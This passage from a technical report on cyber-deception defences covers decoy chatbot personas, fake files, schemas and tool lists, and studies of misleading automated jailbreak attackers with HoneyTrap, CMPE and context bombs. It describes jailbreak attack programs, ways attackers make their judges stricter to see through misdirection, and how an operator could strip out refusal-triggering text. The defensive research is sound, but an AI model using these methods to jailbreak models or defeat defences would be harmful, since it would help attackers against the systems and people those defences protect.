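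Dates need the same care. A log's last entry should match the time the file last changed, and files written by a nightly script should have nighttime timestamps. *AgentSnare* dates its decoy web files 30 to 45 days before the request. A builder should choose each date once and store it, because a date recalculated for every visit would move forward each day. The usual Linux listing command shows the time of day for recent files and the year for files more than about six months old, and a model can easily mix up the two formats.

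The dull files also need contents, since an attacker may open one to test the persona. Short notes and old scripts are easy to write. Spreadsheets and illustrated reports are harder because their charts and tables have to agree with the text and with the real documents they imitate (Nguyen, Liebowitz and colleagues, 2024, *Contextual Chart Generation for Cyber Deception*). If the production agent cannot display spreadsheets, a chat persona can list one and say that it cannot display that format.

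### Why passwords.txt is weak bait

In *Honeyfiles* (2004), Yuill, Zappe and colleagues named "passwords.txt" as a file that would entice most hackers, and *Secure (S)Hell* (2021) still used /passwords.txt as its example of a fake file. The name has been a textbook trap for two decades, so a language model's training data probably describes it as one. It may still catch a hurried intruder or a simple program, because people do save their passwords in files with that name.

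A careful attacker will ask why a file exists. A billing program needs a database password in its settings, so it makes sense for config.yaml to contain one, but a finance assistant has no reason to keep a list of everyone's passwords. Kahlhofer and colleagues distinguish enticing bait, which seems useful for the attacker's goal, from bait that is merely conspicuous. *honeypots and honeyfiles*, a practitioner's guide to ransomware traps, gives "allthebankaccounts.xlsx" as a name to avoid, but also warns against making the bait hard to find.

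Attack agents behave similarly. In the *AgentSnare* test, they ignored six of the 13 fixed traps because the bait was unrelated to the weakness they were pursuing. A chat persona has an advantage because the attacker often names what they want. If they ask how the billing program connects to its database, the persona can reply with a fake settings file that shows the connection.

### What a schema has to get right

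A schema lists a database's tables, their columns and the foreign keys that link them. A foreign key is a column whose values must match a row in another table. If payments has an invoice_id foreign key, there must be an invoices table with a matching column, and every payment must refer to an invoice that exists. The sample rows must also fit the declared types, so a two-letter country column cannot contain "Germany".

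When a model makes up each answer, its row counts can contradict the rows it shows. It may report 9,480 invoices and then, when asked for the newest, show number 412. The best protection is to build the fake tables in a real database program, isolated from everything else, and run the queries there. The counts will then match the rows, and the model only has to put the results into the persona's words.

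Old databases also contain leftovers, such as a column filled in only for customers who came from an earlier system, or a newer column that is empty in old rows. Invoice numbers usually have gaps where a transaction failed. A few such details, each explained in the ledger, make an invented schema look as though people have used it for years.

The values can still look wrong in bulk. Suppose code spreads 9,480 invoices evenly over 412 customers and draws the amounts evenly between £100 and £9,999. Each customer will have about 23 invoices, whereas a real company would have a few large customers and many small ones. About 11% of the amounts will start with the digit 1, compared with the roughly 30% that Benford's law predicts and that many real sets of financial figures show.

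A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts follow a bell curve, comes much closer:

amount = 600 × e^z

Here z is a random number from the standard bell curve. Half the invoices are under £600, 1% are over about £6,100, and about 29% have amounts starting with the digit 1.

### How well language models wrote fake records

*Database Deception using Large Language Models*, by Landsborough, Rowe and Nguyen of the Naval Postgraduate School and a US Navy laboratory, is the main study of fake database records. The researchers tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all small enough to run on one 16 GB graphics card. They gave each model a table's real schema and up to five real rows, and asked for new rows in the same format. The models were released between September 2023 (Mistral 7B) and March 2025 (Gemma 3), so the results are weak evidence of how well the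 best models of late 2026 would do.

The models filled copies of three databases with 100 rows per table. Northwind describes a grocery shipper and has the most complicated tables, Chinook describes a music shop, and Breeze is a small finance database that the researchers invented. The table shows what share of the generated rows each database accepted.

| Model | Northwind | Chinook | Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
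| Gemma 3, 4B | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 94.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 82.5% | 92.5% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 81.5% | 87.2% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 65.7% | 91.8% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 61.0% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| Mistral, 7B | 54.7% | 56.9% | 43.2% |
| LLaVA, 13B | 46.0% | 44.3% | 87.2% |

Most rejected rows looked reasonable but had the wrong number of columns. A builder can discard those and ask the model again, so the accepted rows that look false matter more. Llama 3.2 sometimes put an invoice's date in the address column, and the database accepted it. The researchers used SQLite, which does not strictly enforce column types and enforces foreign keys only if a program turns that on. They don't mention turning it on, so the accepted rows may contain broken links between tables.

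Numbers were the clearest weakness. Smaller models repeated digits, as in 7777, or wrote sequences such as "456 Oak St." One order had every time on the hour and came from "Towntown", postcode 12345. In a table of past reports from nuclear plants, Gemma 3 produced a date in 2049 and an energy figure of 1234567.8. The paper also lists ten invented employees for Breeze, two of them named Emily Chen. Seven have phone numbers, all ending in four consecutive digits, such as 1234 or 4321. A random number ends that way about once in 700 cases.

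Before the test, the researchers rejected several other local models because they copied the examples, returned database commands or filled rows with placeholders such as "<NAME>". Outright refusal was not the main problem with the local models. The researchers also cite an earlier failure, in which Reti and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Gemini for a database of user information and put both in the category "not possible to execute", which doesn't distinguish refusal from inability.

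Landsborough and colleagues then asked the same eight models whether individual rows were real or AI-generated. Most called nearly everything real. Phi-4 labelled 19% of the invented Northwind orders fake, but also 14% of the real ones. Twelve members of the researchers' team did little better on those orders, labelling 40% of the invented rows and 32% of the real ones fake. In the music database, they suspected real artists more often than invented ones, partly because many of the model's entries were real musicians. An attacker who can download the whole table has a much easier task, because a single row can't reveal a repeated name or a broken link.

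Speed also limits how much fake data a model can write during a conversation. Gemma 3 12B took eight hours and 29 minutes to write 28,437 rows, or about 1.1 seconds per row. The builder should therefore fill the tables beforehand, using a model for the company names and descriptions, and code for the dates, amounts and phone numbers.

### Copying the real schema or inventing one

A decoy schema can be a copy of the real one, an invention, or something in between. A copy will match anything the attacker already knows, but it also shows them how the real database is laid out. Someone who later finds a way to run commands there will know which table to steal. An invented schema reveals nothing about the real database, but it may contradict a field name in the company's public documentation or something the production agent said before the diversion.

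| Option | How well it fits what the attacker knows | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the application with fake secrets | Almost completely | Structure, software versions and real weaknesses |
| Real schema with invented rows | Completely, for table and column names | Every table, column and link |
| Real structure with new names | Poorly, if the attacker knows any real names | The number of tables and how they connect |
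| Publicly visible fields copied, the rest invented | Well, for an outsider | Nothing new |
| Published schema from a similar business, adapted | Moderately | Nothing about the real system, but the attacker may recognise the source |
| Generic schema | Poorly | Nothing |

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* uses a shadow copy that runs the same application on a separate network with its own fake secret. ARTEX's exploits worked on the copy in about half of the runs with a decoy, which shows both how convincing a copy can be and how much an attacker can learn from it. The names of its software containers still gave the copy away, because they differed from the originals and, in seven runs, an attacker who had gained control of the copy could see them.

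The same paper describes a method for planning lures from the real application's source code. One model reads the code and lists likely points of attack, and another designs fake pages and keys around them. A program then rejects any fake page whose address already exists in the real application. Planning cost about two dollars and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. The method could also produce a schema that follows the company's naming style, with code rejecting any invented table that matches a private one. The schema would still reveal the naming style, which is much less useful to an attacker than a list of real tables.

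Landsborough and colleagues copy the real schema and put real rows in the prompt, which creates another leak. About 5% of the distinct pieces of text that the smaller Gemma model wrote for Northwind, and 13% for Chinook, appeared in the original database. Some were probably harmless, such as country names. A builder can avoid the problem by using invented example rows.

Basing decoys on public schemas avoids exposing the company's own. *SchemaDB* (2021) collects public schemas from GitHub, partly for decoy databases, but cautions that they may not resemble the private databases of large companies. An attacker could also search for an unusual column name and find the original, so a builder should combine and rename parts of several schemas.

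Most chat personas work best when they copy only what an outsider can already see and invent the rest. The visible part includes fields in the public API, headings on invoices and anything the production agent has already told this sender. An attacker who is a current or former employee may know more, and is likely to recognize an invented schema as fake. Copying the private tables would fool that person for longer, but it would also reveal the real structure to every other attacker.

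### Fake tool lists

Attackers often ask an assistant for another kind of listing, the tools it has. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to ask a server for its tool list and then call the tools by name. Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* gives the code for a fake server. The defender adds an entry named "vault" to the file where an agent on a developer's computer keeps its list of servers. An intruder who reads the file and connects goes through these steps.

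1. The server introduces itself as "vault" and gives a detailed version number.
2. Asked for its tools, it advertises secrets_vault_read and production_db_query.
3. If the intruder calls secrets_vault_read, it returns a fake AWS key.
4. If the intruder calls anything else, it answers "Access denied. Incident logged."

The server alerts the defender when someone connects, requests the list of tools or calls one. An alert about a call includes the intruder's arguments, such as a database query for administrators' email addresses. The defender loses little when the server refuses the call, because the query already shows what the intruder wants. Refusing also means the server doesn't have to invent rows. Zeltser expects an intruder to mistake the refusal message for a real security control. He also recommends giving tools names that sound like internal services, since a tool called "query" feels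 like bait. He doesn't report testing either idea.

His code is a deliberately small demonstration, and an attacker could expose it in two calls. The vault returns the same AWS key whatever secret is requested, much like the debugging page that made ARTEX suspicious. It also answers "Access denied" to a nonexistent tool name, where a normal server would report an unknown tool. A better version would keep a list of named secrets, return "not found" for other names, and refuse only the calls that, according to the ledger, this account may not make.

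The owner's agent reads the same configuration file and would set off the alarm in every session, so Zeltser disables the fake entry in the agent's settings.

*Building Honey-AI, Part 1*, published by the security-testing vendor Cobalt, describes a fake internal MCP server with a longer list of tools, including read_file, execute_sql, run_shell, get_secrets and send_email, along with resources such as a production table of users. The article gives no results but promises them in a second part. An attacker can test every extra tool, so a decoy that lists run_shell, for example, needs a convincing simulated computer behind it.

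A chat persona should offer only tools that fit its job and any that the production agent has already mentioned. The freight company's finance assistant might have one tool that searches invoices, one that reads billing files and one that queries the billing database. The database tool could describe tables freely but refuse to export customer records, using the same wording for every refusal.

### A four-table schema and a ten-file listing

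In this invented example, the builder writes the finance assistant's story before any attack. The session takes place on 16 March 2026. The database starts in August 2023, when the company moved from an older system.

| Table | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| customers | 412 | customer_id, name, country, created_at, legacy_ref |
| invoices | 9,480 | invoice_id, customer_id, issued_on, due_on, amount, status |
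| payments | 9,126 | payment_id, invoice_id, paid_on, amount |
| shipments | 11,203 | shipment_id, invoice_id, origin, destination, weight_kg |

Each invoice refers to a customer, and each payment and shipment refers to an invoice. The legacy_ref column has values only for customers from the old system. Of the invoices, 8,910 are paid, 512 are open and 58 are void. Customers paid 216 of the paid invoices in two instalments and the rest in one, which gives 9,126 payments.

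| File in /srv/billing | Bytes | Owner | Last changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| README.md | 1,412 | dmarsh | 14 Nov 2024 |
| config.yaml | 688 | dmarsh | 3 Mar 2026 |
| config.yaml.bak | 671 | dmarsh | 9 Sep 2025 |
| schema.sql | 2,904 | dmarsh | 21 Jan 2026 |
| month_end_export.py | 5,230 | dmarsh | 21 Jan 2026 |
| month_end_export.log | 6,118 | svc_billing | 1 Mar 2026 |
| invoices_2026-01.csv | 12,694 | svc_billing | 1 Feb 2026 |
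| invoices_2026-02.csv | 13,791 | svc_billing | 1 Mar 2026 |
| rate_card_2026.xlsx | 38,112 | kpatel | 5 Jan 2026 |
| office_closures.txt | 402 | kpatel | 8 Dec 2025 |

The valuable file is config.yaml, which contains the database password. Its backup names a retired server, which explains why someone edited the settings in March. Before the persona goes live, a script runs these checks:

1. Each file's size equals the length of its stored contents.
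2. Each owner is an account in the ledger, and no log entry or invoice issue date is later than the file's last change.
3. The server, database and account in config.yaml exist in the ledger.
4. The tables and columns in schema.sql match those in the database.
5. Every foreign key finds a row, and every value fits its column's type.
6. The payments for each paid invoice add up to its amount, and none comes before the issue date.
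7. Each monthly export contains the same invoice numbers, issue dates and amounts as the database for that month.
8. Phone numbers, times and amounts contain no runs of consecutive digits or suspiciously round values beyond a set limit.

The planted error is in invoices_2026-02.csv. A model wrote the file separately and gave it 312 invoices, but the database has 298 for February. The file's size is correct for 312 rows and the database is internally consistent, so only the seventh check fails. An attacker could find the mismatch by opening the file and asking how many invoices the company issued in February. Deletions would not be a good explanation for the gap, because this company marks invoices void instead of deleting them.

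To correct it, code regenerates the file from the database with each invoice's status as of 1 March, so an invoice paid on 9 March must appear as open. The new file is about 600 bytes smaller, so the script updates the listing and repeats every check. If an attacker had already seen the file, the builder would instead have to keep it, add 14 invoices and their shipments to the database, and change every total the persona had not yet mentioned.

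## Keeping the attacker engaged and measuring the effect

Once the fake files and tables are ready, the builder has to decide how quickly the persona hands them over. An automated attack tends to stop when a reply looks like complete success, which protects the production agent but wastes little of the attacker's time. If the reply suggests only partial progress, the attacker stays busy and the defender learns more, but the conversation costs more to run.

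### Pacing the replies

A decoy that gives up its best material at once may keep an attacker engaged for less than a minute, since the thieves who took planted AWS keys tried them within ten seconds. If the freight company's finance assistant answers the first suspicious message with config.yaml, its database password and a list of every table, the attacker has what they wanted and no reason to ask anything else, and the defender learns only that somebody wanted a password.

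A decoy that gives nothing away also fails. A human attacker who keeps hearing that the assistant is "looking into it" will soon leave. In an automated attack, the judge will score such replies as failures, so the search continues as if the decoy had refused. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, saw this when they asked a model that no longer refuses harmful requests to write misleading replies. When it followed the instruction and kept the replies safe, the judge often marked them irrelevant.

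The persona should instead answer part of each question and mention something the attacker will want next. AgentSnare works this way, and in tests it kept 57% of the agents' later actions in the decoy. After the sender has seen the settings file and the table names, the finance assistant's story could continue as follows.

| Sender asks for | The persona gives | What is left to pursue |
|---|---|---|
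| Customer records | Column names, the number of customers and a refusal to export rows | The script that does the monthly exports |
| month_end_export.py | The whole script, which runs under the account svc_billing | The log of past runs |
| month_end_export.log | Entries up to 1 March, with the next run due on 1 April | The March export, if the sender comes back |

Attackers are more likely to believe an obstacle, such as the refusal to export rows, if the production agent would impose it too and if it applies every time. The obstacle also has to leave another route open, here the export script, so that the attacker has something else to try. The date in the log gives the attacker a reason to return, so the builder needs to have a file of March invoices in the folder on 1 April, with totals that match the database.

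A decoy can also slow the conversation down. HoneyTrap, the jailbreak defence with several deceptive agents, instructs one agent to pause and then reply vaguely, and Li and colleagues lengthen the pause as the attack develops. The delay gives the defender time to suspend an account or call a colleague. It adds little to an automated attacker's costs, because a waiting program processes no text and can run other sessions. The pauses should stay within the production agent's normal response times, since an assistant that slows down straight after a suspicious question reveals the switch to the decoy.

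### How false successes mislead an automated search

Soosahabi and Namsani of Keysight, a testing equipment vendor, give the fullest mathematical argument for answering falsely. They model an attack program that sends N prompts in each round. The target model replies to each prompt, and a detector examines the reply before it is sent. If the reply looks harmful, the defender replaces it with a refusal or with harmless text written to look like a successful attack. The attacker's judge then scores the replies it receives, and the attacker checks up to K of the highest-scoring ones properly, for example by hand.

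The model has six quantities. The values in the last column are invented for the example below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of prompts that would work if nothing intervened | 100% |
| α_D | Share of harmless replies that the detector flags | 2% |
| β_D | Share of harmful replies that the detector misses | 5% |
| α_A | Share of ordinary harmless replies that the attacker's judge accepts as successes | 5% |
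| β_A | Share of real successes that the judge rejects | 10% |
| γ_A | Share of the defender's misleading replies that the judge accepts | 70% |

With q at 100%, all of the attacker's 1,000 prompts would work without a defence. The detector catches 950 of the harmful replies and misses 50, and the attacker's judge recognises 45 of those 50. If the defender blocks the replies it catches, the judge discards the 950 refusals, and the attacker is left with 45 apparent successes, all of them real.

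If the defender misdirects, the judge accepts 70% of the 950 misleading replies, or 665. The attacker then has 710 apparent successes, of which 45 (6.3%) are real, and can't tell which ones without checking.

The general formula for the share of apparent successes that are real, η, follows the same steps:

η = qβ_D(1 − β_A) / [qβ_D(1 − β_A) + (1 − q)(1 − α_D)α_A + γ_A(q(1 − β_D) + (1 − q)α_D)]

The numerator is the real successes that get past the detector and are recognised by the judge. The denominator adds the ordinary harmless replies that the judge wrongly accepts and the misleading replies it accepts. Under blocking, γ_A is zero, so the last term disappears.

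Misdirection makes less difference when most of the attacker's prompts are poor. If 20% would work, only 9 of about 48 apparent successes under blocking are real (19%), because the judge mistakes some failures for successes even without misdirection. Misdirection lowers that share to 4.7%.

The chance that the attacker finds at least one real success in a round depends on different things under the two defences. Under blocking, in the worst case for the defender (q = 100%) and with independent attempts, it is

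1 − (1 − β_D(1 − β_A))^N

and under misdirection, however many prompts the attacker sends, it is no more than

1 − (1 − η)^K

| Defence | Attacker's effort | Chance of a real, checked success |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 10 prompts | 37% |
| Blocking | 100 prompts | 99% |
| Misdirection | Unlimited prompts, 1 check | At most 6.3% |
| Misdirection | Unlimited prompts, 5 checks | At most 28% |
| Misdirection | Unlimited prompts, 20 checks | At most 73% |
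| Misdirection | Unlimited prompts, 100 checks | At most 99.9% |

When a defence blocks prompts, the attacker can succeed by sending more of them, which takes almost no effort. Misdirection forces the attacker to check whether the responses are real, so its effectiveness depends on how much effort that checking takes.

### What the argument assumes

The claim that an attacker's success approaches 100% under blocking holds only under several conditions. Some harmful replies must get past the detector and be recognisable to the attacker's judge. The attacker must be able to keep trying, which isn't possible if the service suspends the account after ten refusals. And the chance that a new prompt produces an apparent success must not shrink towards zero as the search goes on. Soosahabi and Namsani state this last condition explicitly and prove that the attempts don't otherwise have to be independent.

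The last condition may often not hold. Jin's router missed about 8% of attacks, and he paraphrased 40 attacks 20 times each. If each paraphrase had an independent 8% chance of getting through, about 33 of the 40 attacks would have got past the router at least once, but only one did. Versions of the same request resemble each other, so a detector that catches the first will usually catch the rest.

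The formula for blocking also doesn't model how much an attacker learns from refusals. Soosahabi and Namsani argue that refusals give an attacker useful feedback, but their limit follows from repetition alone and would be the same if the prompts never improved. Refusals matter in the model only because the judge can recognise and discard them.

The model also assumes that the detector and the attacker's judge make errors independently, given what the reply contains. In the researchers' simulation of 100 prompts and one check, blocking often allowed a success rate near 100%. When Llama Guard 3 served as both detector and judge, the rate was 0.1%, because the judge missed the same harmful replies that the detector missed.

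Soosahabi and Namsani concede that their result fails where the attacker can check every attempt easily and directly, for example when trying to obtain a key. This exception matters a great deal for decoy personas. Such an attacker doesn't need a judge, and if the detector misses 5% of harmful replies, the attacker has an even chance of a real success after about 14 prompts, whatever the decoy says in between.

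Many credentials are easy to check, since a single login shows whether a password works. A server that locks accounts after a few failures makes checking harder, and trying a honeytoken also alerts the defender. File listings, schemas and business documents are harder to check from outside, so an automated search is more likely to keep treating them as real. An attacker with other access to the company may still be able to check them.

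### Three automated attacks against misleading replies

Soosahabi and Namsani tested the idea on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its safety rules forbid. Their method, Contextual Misdirection via Progressive Engagement (CMPE), builds each misleading reply in three parts:

1. A small model writes one or two cooperative sentences, as if it were about to help.
2. Code removes the punctuation from the attacker's prompt, adds some connecting words and shuffles the result. The model expands this jumble into about 200 words, which stay on the topic but contain no usable instructions.
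3. The model adds a detailed follow-up question.

The shuffling is a safety measure. When the researchers told the same model to write misleading replies directly, it sometimes produced harmful material instead. One model judge also gave noticeably higher scores to replies that ended with the follow-up question. This supports the advice to end a decoy's reply with a next step, although a model judge's score is only indirect evidence of what would hold a person's interest.

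The main test used 50 harmful requests and two target models: Vicuna, an older model with some safety training, and a version of Llama 3 that no longer refuses. The researchers used three published attack programs to try to get past Llama Guard 3, which examined the targets' replies. PAIR uses a model to rewrite a prompt after each score, GPTFuzz varies a set of prompt templates, and AutoDAN-Turbo builds a collection of reusable strategies. The researchers checked each claimed success with two other models and settled disagreements by hand.

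| Attack program and target | Real successes, blocking | Real successes, CMPE | Runs that ended on a misleading reply | Average length, blocking | Average length, CMPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 44 | 37.5 rounds | 6.8 rounds |
| GPTFuzz, Llama 3 | 10 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 42 | 34.0 rounds | 6.4 rounds |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 43 | 45.4 rounds | 20.4 rounds |
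| PAIR, Llama 3 | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 | 41.4 rounds | 15.8 rounds |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5 | 18.8 epochs | 19.2 epochs |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama 3 | 8 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 26 | 16.3 epochs | 13.0 epochs |

Real successes fell from 41 in 300 runs to one, mainly because GPTFuzz and PAIR counted misleading replies as successes and stopped early. GPTFuzz used less than a fifth of the rounds it needed under blocking. Stopping attacks early protects the model well, but it saves the attacker's budget instead of wasting it. Only AutoDAN-Turbo against Vicuna ran for about as long as before, and it rarely counted a misleading reply as a success. Soosahabi and Namsani think the false replies distorted the scores it used to choose strategies.

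These programs stop at the first apparent success, which helps the defence. Judging by the table of checks, a program that collected 50 apparent successes and tested them all would be much harder to mislead.

An attacker can also make the judge stricter. The researchers added a sentence warning PAIR's judge that the target might return cooperative but useless text, and required two of three repeated replies to pass. The judge then marked 37 of the 50 runs as successful, but in 35 of those it had still accepted a misleading reply. Two runs truly succeeded, compared with five under blocking, a difference that could easily be chance.

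Combining several judges worked better for the attacker, at least in simulation. When three of six judges had to score a reply above 0.7, the group accepted 71% of the misleading replies and rejected 3% of the real successes. When four had to score it above 0.9, those figures were 8% and 18%. Soosahabi and Namsani present this as a trade-off, which it is, but the stricter rule benefits the attacker overall. If the detector misses 5% of harmful replies, switching to the stricter rule raises the attacker's maximum success rate from 6.7% to 35% with one check per round, and from 29% to 88% with five. A more accurate detector lowers these rates. If it misses only 1%, the maximum under the stricter rule is 9.4% with one check and 39% with five.

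These tests included no innocent users, and Soosahabi and Namsani did not study how CMPE would affect them. They accept that a chatbot may still need to give people clear refusals.

### HoneyTrap and the problem of measuring deception

HoneyTrap was also built for jailbreaks, in particular those that spread a harmful request over several turns. It divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions:

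- The Threat Interceptor delays and gives vague first answers.
- The Misdirection Controller writes long, technical-sounding replies that make the attacker think they have nearly succeeded.
- The Forensic Tracker records the attacker's strategy and writes a report.
- The System Harmonizer reviews the others' output and adjusts how deceptive the replies should be.

HoneyTrap becomes more deceptive as its estimate of the probability that the sender is malicious rises. In one example, that estimate goes from 9% to 34% to 55% over three turns as the conversation moves from government transparency towards a defamatory claim about a politician.

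Li and colleagues wrote 100 attack conversations of three to ten turns and compared HoneyTrap with four other defences. They introduced two measures. The first is the share of conversations in which at least one reply misled the attacker. The second is the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) per conversation, as a sign of how much the attack consumed. The table compares HoneyTrap with the best result from any other defence on each model.

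| Target model | Attacks that succeeded, best alternative | Attacks that succeeded, HoneyTrap | Conversations counted as misled, best alternative | Conversations counted as misled, HoneyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.4% | 6.4% | 24.3% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 27.6% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 22.2% | 14.0% | 28.6% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.4% | 9.4% | 32.0% | 67% |

All four targets are two or more generations old, and the attacks had to produce forbidden text rather than files or passwords. Li and colleagues had models score each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful) and counted a reply as misleading if it scored exactly 2. This score describes the text and does not establish that any attacker believed it. A conversation can count as both misled and successful if one reply scores 2 and a later one scores 4.

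The second measure has a similar weakness, because a defence that writes longer replies uses more tokens whether or not the attacker stays to read them. The reported gains are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports an overall improvement of 149% and a 57% advantage on GPT-4 after 20 turns, but elsewhere it states that attackers had to use 19.8 times as many computing resources.

An operator can measure engagement by the share of the persona's replies that lead the sender to follow up on an invented detail. If the persona mentions a fabricated account, svc_billing, and the sender then asks what it can reach, the sender has read the detail and acted on it. This share is a better sign of belief than the length of the conversation, although a careful attacker may also ask such questions to test the story.

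To find out whether the decoy caused the extra activity, the operator can give a random half of the diverted sessions an ordinary refusal instead. The operator should then compare the two groups by the number of later messages, new sessions from the same account and, most importantly, attempts on the production agent. If the decoy doubles the length of conversations but the number of those attempts stays the same, it has produced more records without protecting the production agent.

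### Models that name a trap and take it anyway

*Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper from the security vendor Horizon3.ai, summarises the largest test of how language models react to bait, a 2026 study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They gave 21 models the task that 47 people had done in Kahlhofer and colleagues' Honeyquest experiment. Each model marked the lines it would exploit or avoid in 174 snapshots, where each line was a real weakness, a trap or neutral.

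The models marked a trap for attack in 78.5% of cases, compared with 37% for the people. Rates for individual models ranged from 61% to 92%. The models marked obvious bait, such as fake keys and credentials, most often, at 83% to 100%.

Many of the models also identified likely traps in their written reasoning. When they did, they still marked a trap for attack 73% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 named traps in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick named them in 10% and fell for 68%. Across the 21 models, noticing traps was not reliably related to resisting them.

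The study's design explains part of this. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered once from a fixed prompt, without tools or memory. The models faced no penalty for marking a line, even if it was a trap. They also found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for the people. That is close to their 78.5% rate for traps, as one would expect from a reader who marks anything that looks interesting.

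The same design bears on the study's other main finding, that traps distracted people from real weaknesses but had no reliable effect of this kind on the models. The white paper concludes that an AI attacker takes the bait and the real target together. On paper it can, because a single answer has room for both. In a live attack, each action uses time and part of a limited budget, and a decoy that produces new material can take a large share of that budget, as AgentSnare did. The fixed traps in the same test took very little, which fits the white paper's conclusion.

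Two live tests suggest that agents do act on suspicion. *Rouxii* (2026), a paper on the attack agent of the same name, attributes the jump from 19% to 97% to the prompt alone, because both groups used the same models, operators and workflow. hrbrmstr describes an earlier Tracebit study in which telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success, with a large drop for Claude Opus 4.7. The warning helped the attacker in the Rouxii test and hurt it in the Tracebit study, but it changed behaviour in both. Nobody has tested why naming a trap made so little difference in the Horizon3 study.

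A persona's bait needs a plausible reason to be there, because the persona has to keep the attacker's trust after the first find, and some attackers, whether people or agents, have been warned about decoys. The white paper's advice to make bait obvious and plant it everywhere is reasonable for honeytokens that only need to raise an alert.

### Does a decoy burn the attacker's budget?

Defenders often claim that a decoy uses more of the attacker's resources than their own. Whether this is true depends on how each side's program handles the conversation.

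An attack agent usually rereads the whole transcript before each new message, so the total number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of exchanges. If, for example, each exchange adds 100 tokens from the agent and 300 from the decoy, the agent reads 400 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 312,000 tokens over 40 exchanges.

| Design of the decoy | Tokens the decoy reads in 40 exchanges | Tokens it writes |
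|---|---|---|
| One model that rereads the whole transcript | About 316,000 | 12,000 |
| Four agents that each reread it | About 1.3 million | 12,000 or more |
| One model given 2,000 tokens of instructions and ledger each time | 80,000 | 12,000 |

The decoy writes three times as much visible text as the attacker, and providers usually charge more for writing than for reading, though the attacker may also pay for private reasoning. With the simplest design, the two sides pay roughly the same at equal prices. The defender can pay less than the attacker by using a small model, short extracts from the ledger and code that answers repeat questions. HoneyTrap instead makes several agent calls for each reply. Li and colleagues put the delay at about 300 milliseconds per call, or 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per reply, and count the slower service as part of the defence.

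Sending legitimate users to the decoy by mistake further raises the defender's costs. Where attacks are rare, the decoy may generate most of its tokens for these users.

An attacker may run the attack agent on stolen access to AI models, in which case somebody else pays for it. A long conversation then takes up the attacker's time and perhaps some of a usage limit.

Published tests measure parts of this. Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025), in *Perry*, built a framework at Carnegie Mellon University for testing decoys in emulated networks and ran 55 combinations of attack, defence and network. Attackers driven by language models used 88% to 92% of their commands on decoy machines, though this measures activity, not money. Delays varied widely. One layered strategy slowed attackers by 3% to 49%, depending on how they worked, while a defender who leaked a false map of the network slowed one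 attacker by a factor of 3.2.

Fixed traps cost almost nothing once they are in place. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues include loops that keep an agent repeating work, and Mantis's endless folders serve the same purpose. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, from October 2026, also measures the attacker's time, cost and completed objectives. Tracebit tested nine techniques on seven models in simulated attacks on AWS. The techniques include deceptive documents, false leads and recovery tasks, with names such as "lossy password recovery" and "request pacing".

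Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the techniques cut attack success by up to 91% and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold. The second figure partly follows from the first. If success falls by 91%, the attacker needs about 11 times as many runs for each success, even if no single run becomes more expensive. If both figures describe the same case, the cost of a run only about doubled, and most of the 23-fold increase came from the additional failed runs. The results come from a vendor testing its own techniques, and they concern material planted in a cloud account, not a chat.

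The budget argument for decoy personas still rests on calculation rather than measurement. Neither HoneyTrap nor CMPE compares the attacker's costs with the defender's, and CMPE made two of its three opponents finish sooner. A builder who wants the attacker to spend more should log the attacker's and the defender's token counts from the start, and should expect the defender's cost advantage to come at least as much from running a cheap decoy as from prolonging the conversation.

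### Stopping the agent instead of occupying it

Tracebit first used the term "context bomb" in a different sense. In its July 2026 tests, it meant a short text that triggers an attack agent's own safety rules. The defender hides the text in a decoy secret. When the agent reads the secret, the text enters its working memory and the underlying model refuses to continue. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that passages on dangerous biological topics reliably stopped Western models, while politically sensitive passages in Chinese stopped Chinese models accessed through Chinese providers.

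Tracebit ran five models 152 times in a copy of a company's AWS account with ten possible attack paths. Some runs had no decoys, and others had one decoy containing a context bomb. The Indian Express article *What is context bombing* gives the totals for the two most serious outcomes.

| Outcome | Without a context bomb | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
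| Agent gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Complete compromise of the account | 36% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker, gained administrator access in 93% of runs without a context bomb and in none with one. Kimi K2.6 was the weakest attacker and the least affected. The runs without a context bomb had no decoy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy secret containing it, although a decoy secret without the text seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

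A decoy persona works only if the attacker believes its story, whereas a context bomb works even on an agent that has detected the trap, provided the agent's model was trained to refuse certain topics. Help Net Security notes that Tracebit had not tested models with their safety training removed. An attacker who switches to one may avoid the refusals but lose some of the model's ability, and how much is also unknown.

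Keeping an agent in a convincing conversation also reveals what it is looking for, whereas an agent that stops produces little more than one alert. A human operator can easily notice a sudden refusal in the agent's log, then delete the text that caused it, start again and filter similar passages next time.

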